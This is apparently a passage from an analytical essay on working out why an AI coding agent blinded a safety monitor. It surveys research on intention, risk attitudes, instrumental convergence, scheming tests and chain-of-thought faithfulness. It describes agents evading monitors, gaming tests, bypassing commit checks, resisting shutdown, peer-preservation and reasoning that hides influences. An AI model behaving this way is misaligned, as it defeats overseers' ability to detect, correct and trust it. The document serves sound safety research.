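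None of this settles which goal an agent has. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) discusses an agent that learned CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs through a level to collect a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right. When experimenters moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the end of the level. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, went for the coin wherever it was. Nobody could have told the two agents apart by watching them on the original levels. Similarly, a company that has trained its coding agent to pass speed tests cannot tell from good scores whether the agent's goal is a working monitor or passing the tests.

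### Intention as Ward and colleagues define it

For the premise about changing circumstances, Ward and colleagues supply both a definition and some small tests. They start with an informal definition, in which an agent intended to cause an outcome by its act if some other act would have been just as good for the agent, had that other act also been certain to cause the outcome. Suppose Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire destroys Alice's car. Bob would not have lit the match if the insurance money had been coming anyway, so he intended to collect it. Destroying the car was a side-effect, even though he knew it would happen, because he would still have lit the match if the car had been certain to be destroyed anyway.

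The formal version describes the situation as a causal model, a diagram of which things influence which, with one node for the agent's decision and others for its utility, a number measuring how good the result is by its lights. A policy, π, is a rule for choosing. The agent that follows π intends the outcomes in a set Y if there is an alternative policy π′ for which

E_π[ΣU] ≤ E_π′[ΣU(Y_π | W)]

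and if no smaller set would do. On the left is the total utility the agent expects from what it actually did. On the right is what it would expect from the alternative if someone fixed the outcomes in Y at the values they take under π. W marks the circumstances in which the fixing applies, because chance may bring about by itself what the agent was aiming at. If a network failure happens to leave some logs unread, the coding agent did not intend that, whatever else it was up to. The demand for the smallest set keeps side-effects out.

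Suppose the coding agent must choose between a buggy version that passes the speed test but leaves long logs unread and a correct version that reads everything but fails the test. If each thing the agent values is worth one point, we can check the inequality by comparing the points for each version.

| What the agent values | Buggy version | Correct version | Correct version, if a pass were certain anyway | Correct version, if long logs went unread anyway | Correct version, if both held anyway |
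|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing the test | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Going unread | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

An agent that values only passing the test loses its reason for the bug once a pass is certain. It therefore intended to pass, and the gap in the monitoring was a side-effect, even if the agent foresaw it. For an agent that values only going unread, the pattern is reversed. The agent in the bottom row has both ends, and either would have been enough reason to choose the buggy version. If the pass is guaranteed, it still prefers that version by 2 to 1, and the same is true if the gap is guaranteed. An investigator who removed one reason at a time would conclude that neither mattered. The definition still covers this case because it applies to sets of outcomes, and here the smallest set that removes the agent's reason for the bug when guaranteed contains both.

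In this sense, an agent also intends the means to its goals. Ward and colleagues describe a coffee-fetching robot that resists being switched off, and so intends to stay on, because it can't fetch coffee while off. The coding agent might have the same kind of motive for blinding the monitor. If it plans to cut corners on another job and expects the monitor to stop it, blinding the monitor is a means to finishing that job, so the agent intends to do it.

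Intention also depends on what the agent believes. Louis, driving to his uncle's house to murder him, loses control from nerves and kills a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle. He wanted his uncle dead and caused the death, but he did not intend to kill him in that crash. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can only intend outcomes that it believes its decision causes. If nothing in the files showed the coding agent that this program monitored AI agents, it cannot have meant to escape monitoring.

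The definition is narrow in legal terms. It covers direct intent but not indirect intent, which also includes the almost certain side effects of what someone directly intends. An agent that knowingly blinds a monitor as a side effect of passing a speed test has no direct intent to blind it, but may well have an indirect one. The narrow definition sorts motives correctly for a risk assessor, but it does not excuse the agent, which a company would still not want near its monitor.

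Nobody can look up a language model's utilities, so Ward and colleagues add a definition of intention that uses only behaviour. The agent intends an outcome if Γ(M) ≠ Γ(M′), where Γ(M) is what the agent does in situation M, and M′ is the same situation with the outcome fixed in advance. As before, no smaller set of fixed outcomes would do. They prove that this definition agrees with the utility version if the agent acts optimally whatever changes in the situation and switches to a different action only for a strictly better result.

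They then tried it on GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. When a user with symptoms of a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, the model told the user to call emergency services. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, the model recommended the aspirin, which counts as evidence that it had intended the user to get help. When instructed to make a user say "banana", the model steered the conversation toward the word, stopped once the user said it, and kept trying when the user said "apple" instead. These are single demonstrations on an old model, and the researchers decided case by case whether a reply had meaningfully changed. They illustrate the method but give little evidence of how reliable it is.

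One of them gave a misleading result. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added, "I already know how to make C-4". Taken at face value, this implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues offer two other explanations. Perhaps, like Louis with the pedestrian, the model had not registered what the instructions were for until it read the added sentence. Or perhaps it knew all along, and the mention of C-4 led it to put being harmless ahead of being helpful. Either way, the added sentence did more than fix the outcome that the user knew how to make C-4. Telling the coding agent that the monitor is already blind could cause a similar problem by drawing its attention to monitoring.

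### Objections

The most direct objection to talk of motives is that a language model contains nothing for it to describe. *AI and World Models* (2026) holds that people instinctively credit language models with mental states, but that the models have no beliefs at all. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, hold that such models cannot plausibly have the kinds of intention that would give their words literal meaning. The Othello work counts against the denial of beliefs, since it found states inside a model that play at least part of a belief's role. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's claim concerns the intentions behind speech, so one could accept it and still ask why a model changed a file. A similar reply applies to the comparison of language models to photocopiers, which pass on what people wrote. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language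 Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, argue that the comparison can cover even novel text, which may inherit its meaning from human originals, though they then raise a problem for it. But it doesn't cover actions such as rewriting the monitor.

Murray Shanahan, who has warned against applying words like "believes" and "intends" to language models, has proposed with co-authors that we think of a chatbot as playing a role. The model learned from the writing of many people and can continue a text in many voices, one of which is the helpful assistant that says "I wanted to meet the speed target". A small change to the opening instructions may produce another voice with other aims. Goldstein and Levinstein regard this instability as potentially the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs and desires, since it is hard to see a unified goal behind behaviour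 that shifts with the phrasing of a question.

They sketch two replies. A single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, may underlie the varied behavior. Or each session may produce a separate agent, so that a model asked for poems one day and a game of chess the next produces a chess player that aims to beat you and has no interest in poetry. The second reply fits the monitor case better, because the part a model plays can have real effects. An actor who plays a poisoner kills no one, but when a model plays a coding agent that wants to go unread and its output runs as commands, the logs really do go unread, and the part's aim explains why. The objection still has some force, though. A motive found in one run belongs to that run, under those instructions, and we can't ascribe it to the model in general without looking at more runs. It is also uncertain whether the agent that answers the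 engineer a week later is the one that wrote the code.

A motive can explain what an AI agent did even if the agent feels nothing. The coffee robot has no fear of death, but it resists being switched off because it could not then fetch the coffee. Some will object that a motive needs something at stake, and that a program, which feels neither hunger nor shame, has nothing to lose. Butlin, in *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, defines sentience as the capacity for conscious experiences that feel good or bad, and connects it with whether a being's interests count morally. Stakes matter most for that moral question. They may also matter for Sripada's question of whether one can properly praise, blame or punish an agent that runs on reinforcement learning. We often guess people's motives from what they stand to gain, but we cannot tell what the coding agent had to gain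 from unread logs until we know what its training and instructions made it aim for.

An agent's goals also do not last. Goldstein and Levinstein observe that each session starts from a blank slate, so no stable set of beliefs builds up, and that the goals come from a user's prompt. They add that an agent's dispositions look like a patchwork left by pretraining, fine-tuning and instructions, with no clear order among them. They take these as reasons to keep the question open.

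The objection is weaker for single acts. A motive only has to last as long as the act it explains, and a coding agent can hold to a plan through a long run because the plan is in its transcript. People also forget what they did, but they still had motives at the time. An employee who follows an order has a motive too, even though the goal is borrowed, and investigators worry about cases where the agent did something nobody ordered. Here, the engineer asked for speed, not for a bug. Persistence matters more for the hypothesis that the agent was hiding, since the bug would benefit later runs that remember nothing of this one. However, those runs share the same parameters, and a bug outlasts the session that produced it. Whether an agent would act for the sake of its successors is an open question, and the answer may differ between models. The strongest remaining part of the objection is the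 patchwork, since several weak pulls may have produced the bug together, with none of them dominant.

### A working definition

A motive, then, is an end that the agent represents and acts for, such that it would have acted differently without that end.

The agent must represent the end because a test of behaviour alone would count too many systems as having motives. Ward and colleagues admit that their behavioural test may ascribe intention to anything that adapts when someone intervenes. A thermostat adapts in this way, since it stops heating when the room is warm for other reasons, but it doesn't represent a warm room as something to bring about, or the steps that lead there. The condition that the agent acts for the end comes from Davidson. An agent may register that a bug would hide its logs, and even be disposed to like the idea, but still write the bug for the speed test. The condition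 that the agent would have acted differently without the end makes the claim testable, at least in principle. Where either of two ends would have been enough, as in the bottom row of the table, we have to ask what the agent would have done without both.

An agent could meet these conditions without being conscious or deserving blame. A coding agent that introduced a bug by confusing two variables had no motive for the bug, although the bug had a cause. When an agent skipped the long logs to pass the test, its motive was to pass. It had no motive to blind the monitor, even if it knew that skipping them would do so.

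## Why a capable agent might take a risky action

An investigator who starts with the agent's own explanation tends to look for evidence that fits it. A safer approach is to list every possible cause of the act and rule causes out as evidence comes in.

A risky action has a real chance of causing serious loss, either by defeating the agent's own goal or by harming other people. An agent can reduce one of these risks by increasing the other. If the coding agent had told the engineer that it could not meet the speed target, it would have failed at its task but harmed nobody. Instead, it made the monitor skip long logs, which improved its chances of passing and put the company at risk.

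### The calculated gamble

Perhaps the agent weighed its options and the risky one came out ahead. Suppose a safe option is worth s, and a risky one pays G with probability p and L otherwise. The agent's utility function, u, gives the value it puts on each amount. It takes the gamble if

p·u(G) + (1 − p)·u(L) > u(s)

Suppose success is worth 1, failure is worth 0, and the gamble succeeds one time in ten. A risk-neutral agent has u(x) = x, so the gamble is worth 0.1 to it. A risk-averse agent might have u(x) = √x. The gamble is worth 0.1 to this agent too, because √1 is 1 and √0 is 0, but it values small certain amounts more than the risk-neutral agent does.

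| Safe option (s) | Value to the risk-neutral agent | Its choice | Value to the risk-averse agent | Its choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | Safe | 0.77 | Safe |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | Gamble | 0.22 | Safe |
| 0.005 | 0.005 | Gamble | 0.07 | Gamble |

Neither agent gambles when the safe option is decent. When the safe option is worth 0.05, only the risk-neutral agent gambles, and when it is worth less than 0.01, even the cautious agent takes a gamble that fails nine times in ten. An agent that is about to fail has little to lose. If the coding agent cares only about passing the speed test, admitting that it can't pass is worth almost nothing to it, so it may gamble on a shortcut even though it did an easier job honestly an hour before. One risky act is therefore poor evidence of a taste for risk, so the investigator also needs to know what the agent stood to get by playing safe.

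A limit on the agent's losses has a similar effect. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with an assistant talking to an impatient user. A satisfied user adds 10 points to the assistant's budget and a neutral one adds 1, while a dissatisfied user subtracts 20 and a very dissatisfied one subtracts 100. If the budget reaches zero, the user leaves and the assistant can earn no more points.

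The assistant can ask for more detail, which always leaves the user neutral. It can give a moderate answer, which satisfies the user 90% of the time and otherwise dissatisfies them. Or it can give an extremely detailed answer, which satisfies the user 95% of the time and otherwise leaves them very dissatisfied. These options are worth 1, 7 and 4.5 points on average, so the moderate answer is best. But if the assistant has 10 points left and expects only one more exchange, it cannot lose more than 10 points. The averages then become 1, 8 and 9, which makes the extremely detailed answer best.

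This assistant might take a risk, even though nobody gave it a liking for risk, because it doesn't bear the full loss from a bad outcome, much as a trading agent isn't liable for the debts of the firm it bankrupts. The limit on its losses can also make it cautious when many exchanges lie ahead, because running out of points means losing everything it could have earned in them. Jarne Ornia and colleagues conclude that the same constraint can make an agent either timid or reckless, depending on how much it has left and how much time remains.

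### Models' attitudes to risk

These examples assume that the agent calculates and that we know its utility function. To find out how real models choose, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, offered them a choice between a 50% chance of 20 tokens (a made-up currency) and a guaranteed payment of between 5 and 15 tokens. They looked for the amount at which each model switched from the gamble to the guaranteed payment. A model that switches well below 10 is risk-averse, since it gives up some of its average winnings for certainty.

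OpenAI's full-size models have become less cautious on this measure. GPT-4.1 switched at 7.57 tokens, GPT-5.1 at 9.29 and GPT-5.6 at 9.49, which Mikaelson and colleagues count as risk-neutral. Older models from most developers could also work out the average payoff, but they more often chose against it because of details in the story. Among the answers that followed the average, 35% from an older GPT model never engaged with the story, compared with 93% from a newer one. Several leading models also took little notice of legal or ethical constraints in the scenarios. Such an agent could be dangerous when honest work is unlikely to succeed, because it would barely consider the rule it was about to break.

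GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 became more risk-averse as the stakes rose. When a bet was worth $10 on average, GPT-5.6 Sol was risk-neutral, but at $10 million it would give up about 8% of the average value for a certain payout. Claude Sonnet 5 would give up 10% at $10 and 24% at $10 million.

Claude Opus 5 was the most cautious of the leading models, particularly in scenarios about its own autonomy and influence. One scenario offered a choice between an oversight system that guaranteed the model a fixed number of decisions per hundred without human review and one that gave it either 80 or 10, with equal chances. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol calculated that the gamble averaged 45 and preferred it to a guaranteed 34. Opus 5 preferred even a guaranteed 14 to the gamble. It wrote that oversight catches errors it might not detect itself, and that it did not value independent decisions for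 their own sake.

If this explanation is accurate, the choice had little to do with fear of risk, since Opus 5 did not much want the prize. Mikaelson and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish disliking risk from having little use for a bigger payoff, and they doubt that models' explanations reliably give the actual reasons. The experiment also used only bets with even odds, whereas the most worrying gambles are unlikely to pay off, and choices between lotteries may not predict what an agent does on a real job.

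Earlier results are more mixed. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) estimated utility functions from models' decisions about which contracts to take. It found that every model was risk-averse at every level of wealth, but that most were less so once they had lost a certain amount. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (2025), six models played a slot machine. After a loss, some redefined their goal as winning back the original stake and used that to justify a much larger bet. All six used more of this loss-chasing language per game when the prompt gave them a goal, but only four did so in the decisions that followed a loss. Because this measure counts words, it is better evidence of how the models justified their bets than of why they made them.

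A risky choice may also come from a mistaken belief about the danger. In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) tried to separate such beliefs from attitudes to risk by asking six models and 100 people to judge the danger of a situation before choosing what to do. The tasks were flying a drone, sorting patients by urgency and investing money. Five of the models kept almost the same order from most to least cautious in all three tasks. Grok 4 took the most risks of the six with the drone and the fewest with patients and money, so an investigator who had seen it only sort patients would have badly misjudged how it would fly the drone. When investigating a coding agent, the equivalent first step is to find out how likely it thought the shortcut was to cause harm.

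### Training AIs to turn down long shots

Some researchers want to train AIs to find such gambles less appealing. Their concern is a misaligned AI, one whose goals are not those its developers intended, that expects its developers to modify it or shut it down once they notice. Its safe option is worth almost nothing, so it has little to lose by rebelling. In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill propose paying such AIs for their work so that they have something to lose. They also propose training AIs to be risk-averse about resources such as money and computing power, so that the payments can be small.

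A risk-neutral AI that thinks it has a 50% chance of taking over the universe would want more than half the universe in return for cooperating. Suppose instead that the AI's utility for w dollars is u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w). This never rises above 1, however large w becomes, so a 50% chance of everything is worth at most 0.5. If the AI thinks there is a 51% chance that people will keep a promise to pay it x dollars, it prefers to cooperate when

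0.51 · (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5

The smallest whole-dollar offer that satisfies this is $394. For an AI that discounts future payments by 10% a year, that comes to about 10 cents a day.

Making an AI more risk-averse does not always make it safer. An AI that was too cautious would rather steal $10 with a 99% chance of success than cooperate for a 51% chance of $394. The proposal also depends on the AI believing that people are more likely to pay it than its rebellion is to succeed. Forethought concedes that an extremely powerful AI might be too sure of winning, and directs the proposal mainly at the less powerful systems that come before it. A cautious AI might also do worse at work whose quality people find hard to check, including safety research.

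Developers can train an AI to be cautious only with small sums, so its caution has to carry over to stakes it has never encountered. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on low-stakes choices and then offered it astronomically large ones. The model chose the safe, cooperative option 2% of the time before training and about 70% of the time after training with the best methods. Despite this large change, the researchers do not think its caution is consistent enough to be a reliable failsafe. That seems right, since a single successful rebellion could be irreversible.

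Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, taught models a character instead of showing them examples of the right choice. They wrote short first-person descriptions, with lines such as "I am risk-averse, not timid", and trained four open models to behave as though the description were always in front of them. The two Gemma models took on the character almost fully, while the two Qwen models improved much less. General ability hardly changed, but all four models became more inclined to prefer an immediate reward. The gain in risk aversion may not be worth this in an agent tempted to take a shortcut now and leave the consequences for later.

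### Power and survival as means to other ends

An agent might also take a risk to protect itself or gain influence, even if it was never trained to want either. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain tendencies, or "drives", unless someone explicitly counteracts them. Like the coffee robot, a system that wants only to make paperclips has a reason to keep running. It also has reasons to stop anyone from changing its goal and to gather more resources, since both would lead to more paperclips. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), from Omohundro's organisation Self-Aware Systems, adds that such a system might copy itself as insurance against damage. Even then, it would try to survive, because it would be more certain of its own commitment to the goal than of anyone else's.

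The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed this into the instrumental convergence thesis, the claim that agents with very different final goals will pursue many of the same means. For example, suppose an agent can accept being switched off, which leads to one outcome, or keep running, which lets it choose among three others. If we know nothing about its goals, each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be its favourite, so there is a three in four chance that it has to keep running to get the outcome it prefers. Alexander Turner and co-authors worked out a mathematical version of the argument in "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power".

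Philosophers have found several weak points in the instrumental convergence thesis. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow used decision theory to examine agents with randomly chosen desires, and found that rationality biases them towards certain choices, such as preserving their desires, as Bostrom expected. It also biases them towards leaving less to chance, which could count against a rebellion that might fail. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that two existing accounts of what it means for power to "promote" a goal, one based on probability and the other on fit, do not support the dangerous version of the thesis.

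In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a colleague argue that a rational agent need not protect its goals. An agent that gives up a goal and then stops pursuing it has never neglected that goal while holding it. A coding agent could therefore accept retraining without being irrational, though the argument does not rule out an agent that cares whether its goals survive.

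Rob Bensinger has defended a more extreme thesis, about plans rather than agents. He thinks that if someone picked a plan at random from all those that would achieve some superhumanly ambitious technological goal, carrying it out would very probably kill everyone. The post *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology* disputes this. Real AI systems do not choose plans at random. Whether a system chooses a dangerous plan depends on how it searches for plans and what other goals it has.

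The general argument makes this explanation worth considering, but it is not evidence that a particular agent acted for this reason. Almost any agent with something to hide would benefit from blinding the monitor, but that does not show that this agent noticed the benefit or had anything to hide. Experiments have produced some suggestive behaviour, including blackmail by models facing replacement and resistance to shutdown. However, during the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face, some agents sacrificed their own runs, which does not fit a simple wish to survive.

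It also matters whether an agent acts this way unprompted. *SchemeArena* (2026) tests for scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that an agent's developers or users did not intend, while changing one condition at a time. It separately examines when agents scheme on their own and what lets them succeed when given guidance. Investigators also have to separate these questions, because an agent that can disable a monitor when asked may never choose to.

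### Zeal for the task and the pursuit of a score

An agent may also take a risky action because it is too intent on its assigned task. If an engineer asks for a faster monitor, a zealous agent might use a password it found in a file or another team's server without permission. It puts other people at risk while pursuing the goal it was given. An agent that seeks the score tries to make the test pass, whether or not the monitor works.

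Among METR's incidents, zeal better explains the agents that overreached to finish a task, while score-seeking better explains those that only wanted to appear to have finished. Zeal is a poor fit for the monitor case unless the agent overlooked the effect of its change, because an agent that wanted a better monitor would not knowingly make it ignore the logs. Zeal would be a better fit for the case of the borrowed server.

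Like the goals of the two CoinRun agents, these motives can lead to the same behaviour throughout training. Reinforcement learning favours one motive over another only if the two lead to different behaviour. The behavioral selection model starts from this premise to predict which motives training will produce.

Suppose a company trains coding agents on a hundred tasks, and on ten of them a shortcut scores better than honest work. An agent that cares about working software does the honest work on all hundred and loses points on those ten. An agent that cares about the score takes the shortcuts, and so does an agent that wants influence, if it expects a high score to get it deployed. Training then favours these two equally over the honest agent. If the company fixes the ten faulty tests, all three agents behave alike and training favours none of them.

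Even if they behave almost identically in training, they could act very differently in deployment, where the scorer is absent and there may be a real chance to gain influence. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* gives this as the main reason to distinguish between motives. The same post argues that the model is useful for the short and medium term, but notes that it leaves out the effect of reflection. An agent that reasons at length about what it wants could arrive at an aim that training never selected. In practice, the model gives investigators a reason to examine the training tasks. If those tasks often rewarded shortcuts, that is enough to explain the monitor bug.

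### Mistakes, pretence and habit

In the remaining explanations, the agent may not have knowingly taken a risk. It may have misunderstood what it was allowed to do. Suppose the company's instructions let agents drop "unneeded" log entries, and the coding agent took this to cover long ones. It would have broken the rule unintentionally, and clearer instructions would be enough to fix the problem. An agent that knew the rule and ignored it could claim the same misunderstanding afterwards, so the investigator has to check what the instructions said and whether the agent opened the file containing them.

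An agent might take a risky action because it believes it is in a game or a test, where nobody can be hurt and breaking into a system may be the goal. Tests often look artificial. In *SchemeArena*, for example, another model, GPT-4o, makes up the results of the agent's tool calls. But suspecting a test can also make an agent more careful. Forethought expects AIs to realise that any apparent chance to take over might be a test, which lowers their estimate of success. So an agent's belief that it was in a test does not by itself explain a risky action, and an investigator also needs to know what the agent thought the test was for.

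An agent may take a risky action because it is playing a character or following the agents around it. Dhoot and colleagues found that all four of their models readily took on a cautious character when the prompt described one, and a description of a reckless character might also work. Other agents can have a surprisingly strong influence. In *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, Yang gave four models decisions about shutdown, with and without information about a peer. With that information, GPT-4o's rate of self-preservation rose from 1% to 43%, and Gemini 3 Flash's from 2% to 83%. An investigator who reran the agent alone, without the messages it had received, might see nothing wrong with it.

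Finally, the agent may not have weighed anything. A habit left by training can produce a risky act in a situation the habit doesn't fit. Dhoot and colleagues compared their method with models trained, using other researchers' recipes, on worked examples of cautious choices. When asked to allocate money freely instead of choosing from a menu of options, those models often answered in the format of their training examples and staked the whole budget on the gamble.

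The wording of a question can also affect behaviour more than its substance. Claude Opus 5.5 often refused to answer the questions in Mikaelson and colleagues' experiment. On the question about autonomy, it refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first, but 1% of the time when the safe option came first. The decision was the same in both cases, so an attitude to autonomy can't explain the difference. A safety filter seems to have reacted to the wording. When behaviour changes this much with the order of the options, investigators should check whether something in the prompt triggered it before they look for a motive.

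### The explanations side by side

More than one of the explanations below can be true at once, and an investigator can rarely tell from the agent's words which ones are. The coding agent replied that it skipped the long logs to meet the speed target and overlooked the effect on monitoring, but an agent might say that under almost any of these explanations. The last column lists what an investigator could check instead.

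| Explanation | What the agent would probably say | What else would be true if it were right |
|---|---|---|
| Calculated gamble | "I couldn't meet the target honestly, so I took a chance." | It plays safe when it has an acceptable fallback or a smaller chance of success. |
| Misjudged danger | "I didn't expect important logs to be that long." | Its estimate of the danger was too low, and it avoids the shortcut once it has the right figure. |
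| Self-preservation or power | "I did it for speed", with no mention of its own logs. | It had seen that the monitor read its logs, and it takes similar steps where they do nothing for the task. |
| Zeal for the task | "The monitor had to be faster." | It oversteps its authority on other jobs, but avoids shortcuts that it knows would ruin the result. |
| Seeking the score | "All the tests pass." | The bug disappears when the test checks coverage, and the agent's work gets worse where nobody measures it. |
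| Confusion about the rules | "I thought the instructions allowed it." | The instructions it read were unclear, it did not hide the change, and a clear rule stops it. |
| Taking it for a game or test | "This looked like a test environment." | Something in its files looked artificial, and it acts differently when the setting looks real. |
| Following a role or other agents | "My instructions put speed first", or "The other agents were doing it." | The behaviour changes when someone rewrites the role or removes the other agents' messages. |
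| Habit from training | Whatever justification best fits the code. | The same lines turn up in programs where they serve no purpose, and a small change of wording can remove them. |

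## Reading the reasoning an agent writes while it acts

The coding agent explained itself a week after it changed the monitor. If the company kept the transcript, the engineer can also read what the agent wrote before the change, when nobody had asked it for a reason. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that reading a model's reasoning can catch misbehaviour far more effectively than watching its actions and outputs alone.

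The reasoning can also suggest explanations that nobody had considered. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post about investigating why models misbehave, describes Claude Opus 4.5 making up web search results when the real ones contained fake defamatory claims about its developer, Anthropic. This looked like deception, but on closer inspection the model had mistaken the planted claims for an attacker's attempt to manipulate it, and its training had taught it to ignore such attempts. The post argues that investigators would need readable reasoning even with a perfect method for answering yes-or-no questions about a model, because they would still have to know which questions to ask.

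### Marking up a transcript

The engineer needs the raw reasoning. Companies often give users only a summary, which can omit a brief but important remark. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, accept that developers have reasons to withhold the raw text, since rivals could train their own models on it and it sometimes contains dangerous information. They recommend giving access to qualified outsiders, as several companies did when they let METR read their internal models' reasoning. Even the raw text may be hard to follow. In a recent report on misaligned agents, OpenAI printed plain-language interpretations alongside the original reasoning, and a careful reader would check the interpretations against the original.

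The engineer marks every mention of a goal, a risk, a rule or an alternative in the coding agent's reasoning, then checks whether anything else in the text depends on that mention.

| Line in the reasoning | What it mentions | What the text does with it |
|---|---|---|
| "The test allows two seconds and the monitor takes nine." | An end: passing the test | The decision solves this problem. |
| "The monitor has to cover every agent." | A rule | Nothing. The agent never returns to it. |
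| "An index would help, but I'd have to change the log format." | An alternative | The agent rejects it because of its cost. |
| "The long logs take most of the time, so skip them." | The decision | The rest of the work follows from it. |
| "Long logs are mostly routine anyway." | A risk | It plays down the risk after the decision. |
| "A faster monitor is better for safety." | Another end: safety | It justifies the decision after the fact. |

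The speed test is the best candidate for the agent's actual reason, because the decision would make no sense without it. Safety is a much weaker candidate, since it comes up only after the agent has decided. The agent may have been responding to safety earlier without writing it down, but nothing in the text supports that.

An agent weighs a reason if it compares the reason with something else or relies on it in a later step. Here the agent weighed the index but only asserted the rule. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, needed a similar distinction to label millions of pieces of reasoning. Their labels were "not mentioned", "mentioned" and "influential", and only the last counted as acknowledging an influence. Models often begin by restating every fact in the prompt and then use only a few of them, so a keyword search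 would overstate how often they acknowledge an influence.

A rule that the agent only mentions can still be important evidence. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* classes a harmful act as misalignment if the system knew it was violating the user's intent and went ahead, and as a mistake if it did not realise it was causing harm. The line about covering every agent suggests that this agent knew the requirement, which makes an innocent misunderstanding less likely, but it isn't evidence of a motive for hiding.

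The point in the reasoning where a model makes its decision can be hard to identify. Bürger and colleagues located it by stopping a model at 20 points in its reasoning, making it answer immediately each time, and finding the earliest point after which its answer no longer changed. Reasoning after that point may be justification for a choice the model has already made.

One transcript is also a small sample. In *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, researchers asked the model Kimi K2 Thinking to add an automatic check to a code library and commit the change. The library already contained many errors, which blocked the commit, and in 13% of runs the model bypassed the check instead of fixing them. Its reasoning in these runs often included remarks such as "Fixing the errors would be a lot of work" and claims that its own approach was more proper than the user's. The remarks about effort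 suggest laziness as a motive, while the claims about propriety read as justifications. The researchers then tested whether laziness was the motive by varying the number of errors.

### The hint experiments

All this assumes that the text reflects what influenced the model. Researchers test the assumption by planting an influence and checking whether the model's reasoning mentions it. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues used prompts that favoured a particular answer, for example by attributing it to an expert. The prompts shifted the models' answers, but the models' explanations did not mention this influence.

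*Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (Chen et al., 2025) adapted the method to models trained to reason at length. A model first answers a multiple-choice question without a hint and picks, say, B. It then gets the same question with a hint that the answer is D. If it switches to D, the experimenters count the answer as influenced by the hint. The faithfulness rate is the share of influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint. It was 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1, and unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer than faithful reasoning. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) reports that reasoning models in its experiments denied seeing any hint while demonstrably using it.

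Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the experiment on 12 openly available models with 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases and acknowledged the hint in their reasoning in 69.7% of them. This rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models, with no clear relation to model size, and also varied with the kind of hint.

| Hint in favour of a wrong answer | Influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledged the hint |
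|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question lists this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% |

The models acknowledged hints that involved breaking rules more often than hints that applied social pressure. Young cites a similar result by other researchers, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. An investigator may therefore be more likely to find a mention of a stolen password in an agent's reasoning than a mention of the engineer's evident hurry.

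DeepSeek-R1's acknowledgement rate was 74.8% in Young's experiment, almost twice what Chen and colleagues had found. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a looser standard for acknowledgement. When Young classified the same 10,276 cases by a different method, the overall rate rose from 69.7% to 82.6%. Young also counts every switch to the hinted answer as caused by the hint, although a model might sometimes have switched by chance. An engineer therefore can't look up a fixed rate and apply it to her agent. The experiments do establish that a reason can affect a model's answer without appearing in its written reasoning, and that this is common.

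A model's final answer is a worse guide to a hint's influence than its reasoning. In a rough keyword count, Young found words associated with the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and zero, so someone who saw only its answers would have concluded that the hints played no part.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning on ordinary benchmark questions, without artificial hints. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two logically contradictory questions, with a different argument each time.

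In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied how a hint affects a model's answer when its reasoning doesn't mention the hint. They chose 40 questions on which a hint had changed a model's answers, and for each took one piece of reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then gave the model the question without the hint, added the opening sentences of that reasoning, and let it continue. The more of the reasoning they included, the more often the model reached the hinted answer. The increase was usually gradual, and no single sentence accounted for it.

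Macar and colleagues call this nudged reasoning. They argue that the model does reason its way to the answer, but the hint biases many small choices along the way, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider. The word "Wait", which often marks a change of mind, appeared 30% less often when the model had seen a hint. An investigator who searches such reasoning for a lie may not find one.

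### When an agent needs to reason on the page

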